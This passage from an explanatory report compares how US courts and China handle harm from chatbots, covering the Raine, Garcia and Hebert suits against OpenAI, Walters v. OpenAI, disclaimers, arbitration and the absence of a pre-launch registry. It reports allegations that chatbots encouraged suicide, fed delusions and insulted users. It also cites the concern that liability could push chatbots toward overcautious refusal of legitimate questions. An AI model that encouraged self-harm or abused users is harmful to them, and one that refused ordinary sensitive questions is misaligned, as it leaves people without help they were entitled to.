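The next ruling may come from California, where the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after he died by suicide that year at 16. They claim wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They argue in part that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains.

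OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer, summarised in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), it said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. Both points would matter in the Californian user's depression case, where the company would look for an earlier illness and for every message in which its chatbot behaved well.

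On 3 February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate *Raine* with 11 other cases and stayed them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Only five of the eight cases described in the motion for coordination involve a death, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), so MLex's description of all 12 as wrongful death suits is too broad. There is still no known ruling in *Raine* on whether ChatGPT is a product, whether its answers are protected speech or whether it caused the death.

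Other plaintiffs claim psychological harm to themselves, which makes their cases closer to the depression version:

| Case | Alleged harm | Known position |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Most claims survived in May 2025; settlement agreed in January 2026 |
| *Raine* | Suicide of a 16-year-old | Coordinated in February 2026; no known ruling on the merits |
| *Hebert v. OpenAI* | Psychological harm from using ChatGPT in 2025 | Filed as a case related to the coordinated proceeding |
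| Suit by a Californian man with bipolar disorder | Deeper delusions and encouragement to attempt suicide | Filed in July 2026 |
| Eight state suits | Misleading safety claims and harm to consumers | Filed in October 2026 |

Paul Hebert's complaint alleges design defect, failure to warn and intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Tech Observer. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes the July case, in which the plaintiff blames a lack of safeguards. Both cases could test how far US product liability covers mental illness without death or physical injury.

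Many states restrict negligence claims for purely emotional harm, often by requiring physical danger or a special relationship. The user with depression would therefore start with a stronger claim in Austria, under the EU's new directive, than in much of the United States. He would struggle in either place to prove that two rude replies made him ill. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI describe long and intense use, which makes a causal link more plausible.

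### False promises and useless answers

A chatbot's false statement about a person can lead to a defamation claim. In the leading early case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters faced accusations of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 because the journalist had not believed the answer, OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and Walters had shown neither negligence nor damage. The Hangzhou court reasoned similarly in Liang's case.

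Liang would probably lose in the United States too, because a reasonable person would not expect the company to keep such a promise. If a shop's own chatbot promised a customer a refund, the customer would have a better argument, as in China.

A paying user who gets a useless answer can claim that he did not receive the service he bought. But US companies have wide freedom to disclaim warranties and limit damages in their terms, while the EU gives general disclaimers much less effect. Many US companies also require individual arbitration, a private procedure that replaces a court case. The refund for a day's failure would again be tiny, so few people would go through arbitration over it.

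### No general registry before launch

The United States has no equivalent of China's generative AI filing. A company can release a general chatbot nationwide without sending officials test questions, test accounts or a safety assessment, and users have no national list to check. Under state law, companion chatbots need protocols and notices, but neither SB 243 nor the New York law requires operators to get approval first.

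The frontier laws add some disclosure at the top of the market. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and New York has opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers (2026). Because that registration identifies companies rather than individual services, as China's list does, a small app with an abusive persona could appear in China's list and in no US one.

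This difference matters less than it seems for the Yuanbao insults, because Tencent had to go through filing in China and its chatbot still abused users. The recommended tests are unlikely to find such rare faults. But without a filing, a US user or official may have no pre-launch record to request, so evidence usually emerges only after someone sues or an agency issues a subpoena.

### The case for relying on lawsuits, and against it

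Supporters of litigation can point out that courts need no new statute. The plaintiffs in *Garcia* and *Raine* relied on old rules on negligence and defective products to sue over a kind of harm that legislators had not foreseen. Lawsuits also let each side demand relevant documents from the other before trial, so a plaintiff may obtain conversation logs, test results and internal warnings that a Chinese user would struggle to see.

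The threat of large awards may change products as well. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that once a chatbot counts as a product, it falls under a well-developed body of law that some call "highly punitive". Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025, while facing several lawsuits. Regulators and journalists were also pressing the company, so the lawsuits may have been only part of the reason.

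Free speech advocates object that if lawsuits succeed too easily, fear of liability could lead providers to make chatbots refuse sensitive but legitimate questions. A user who wanted to talk about a bereavement might receive only a helpline number. This would replace some dangerous answers with useless ones, as China's strict content duties may also do.

Many harms also never reach a court. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability works well when the parties know more about a risk than the regulator does, but badly when the company cannot pay for the damage or is unlikely to be sued, for instance because the harm is spread thinly over many people.

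Both parts of his argument apply to chatbot abuse. Tencent knows more about Yuanbao's faults than any official, which favours liability. But few insulted users have a loss worth suing over, as Xu argues about China, which favours regulation. Class actions can combine small claims, but many user agreements forbid them, and they cannot create a legal right to compensation for rudeness. The families in *Garcia* and *Raine* had lawyers because the alleged harm was a child's death. The student who received Gemini's message had a screenshot and a statement from Google, but no known legal claim.
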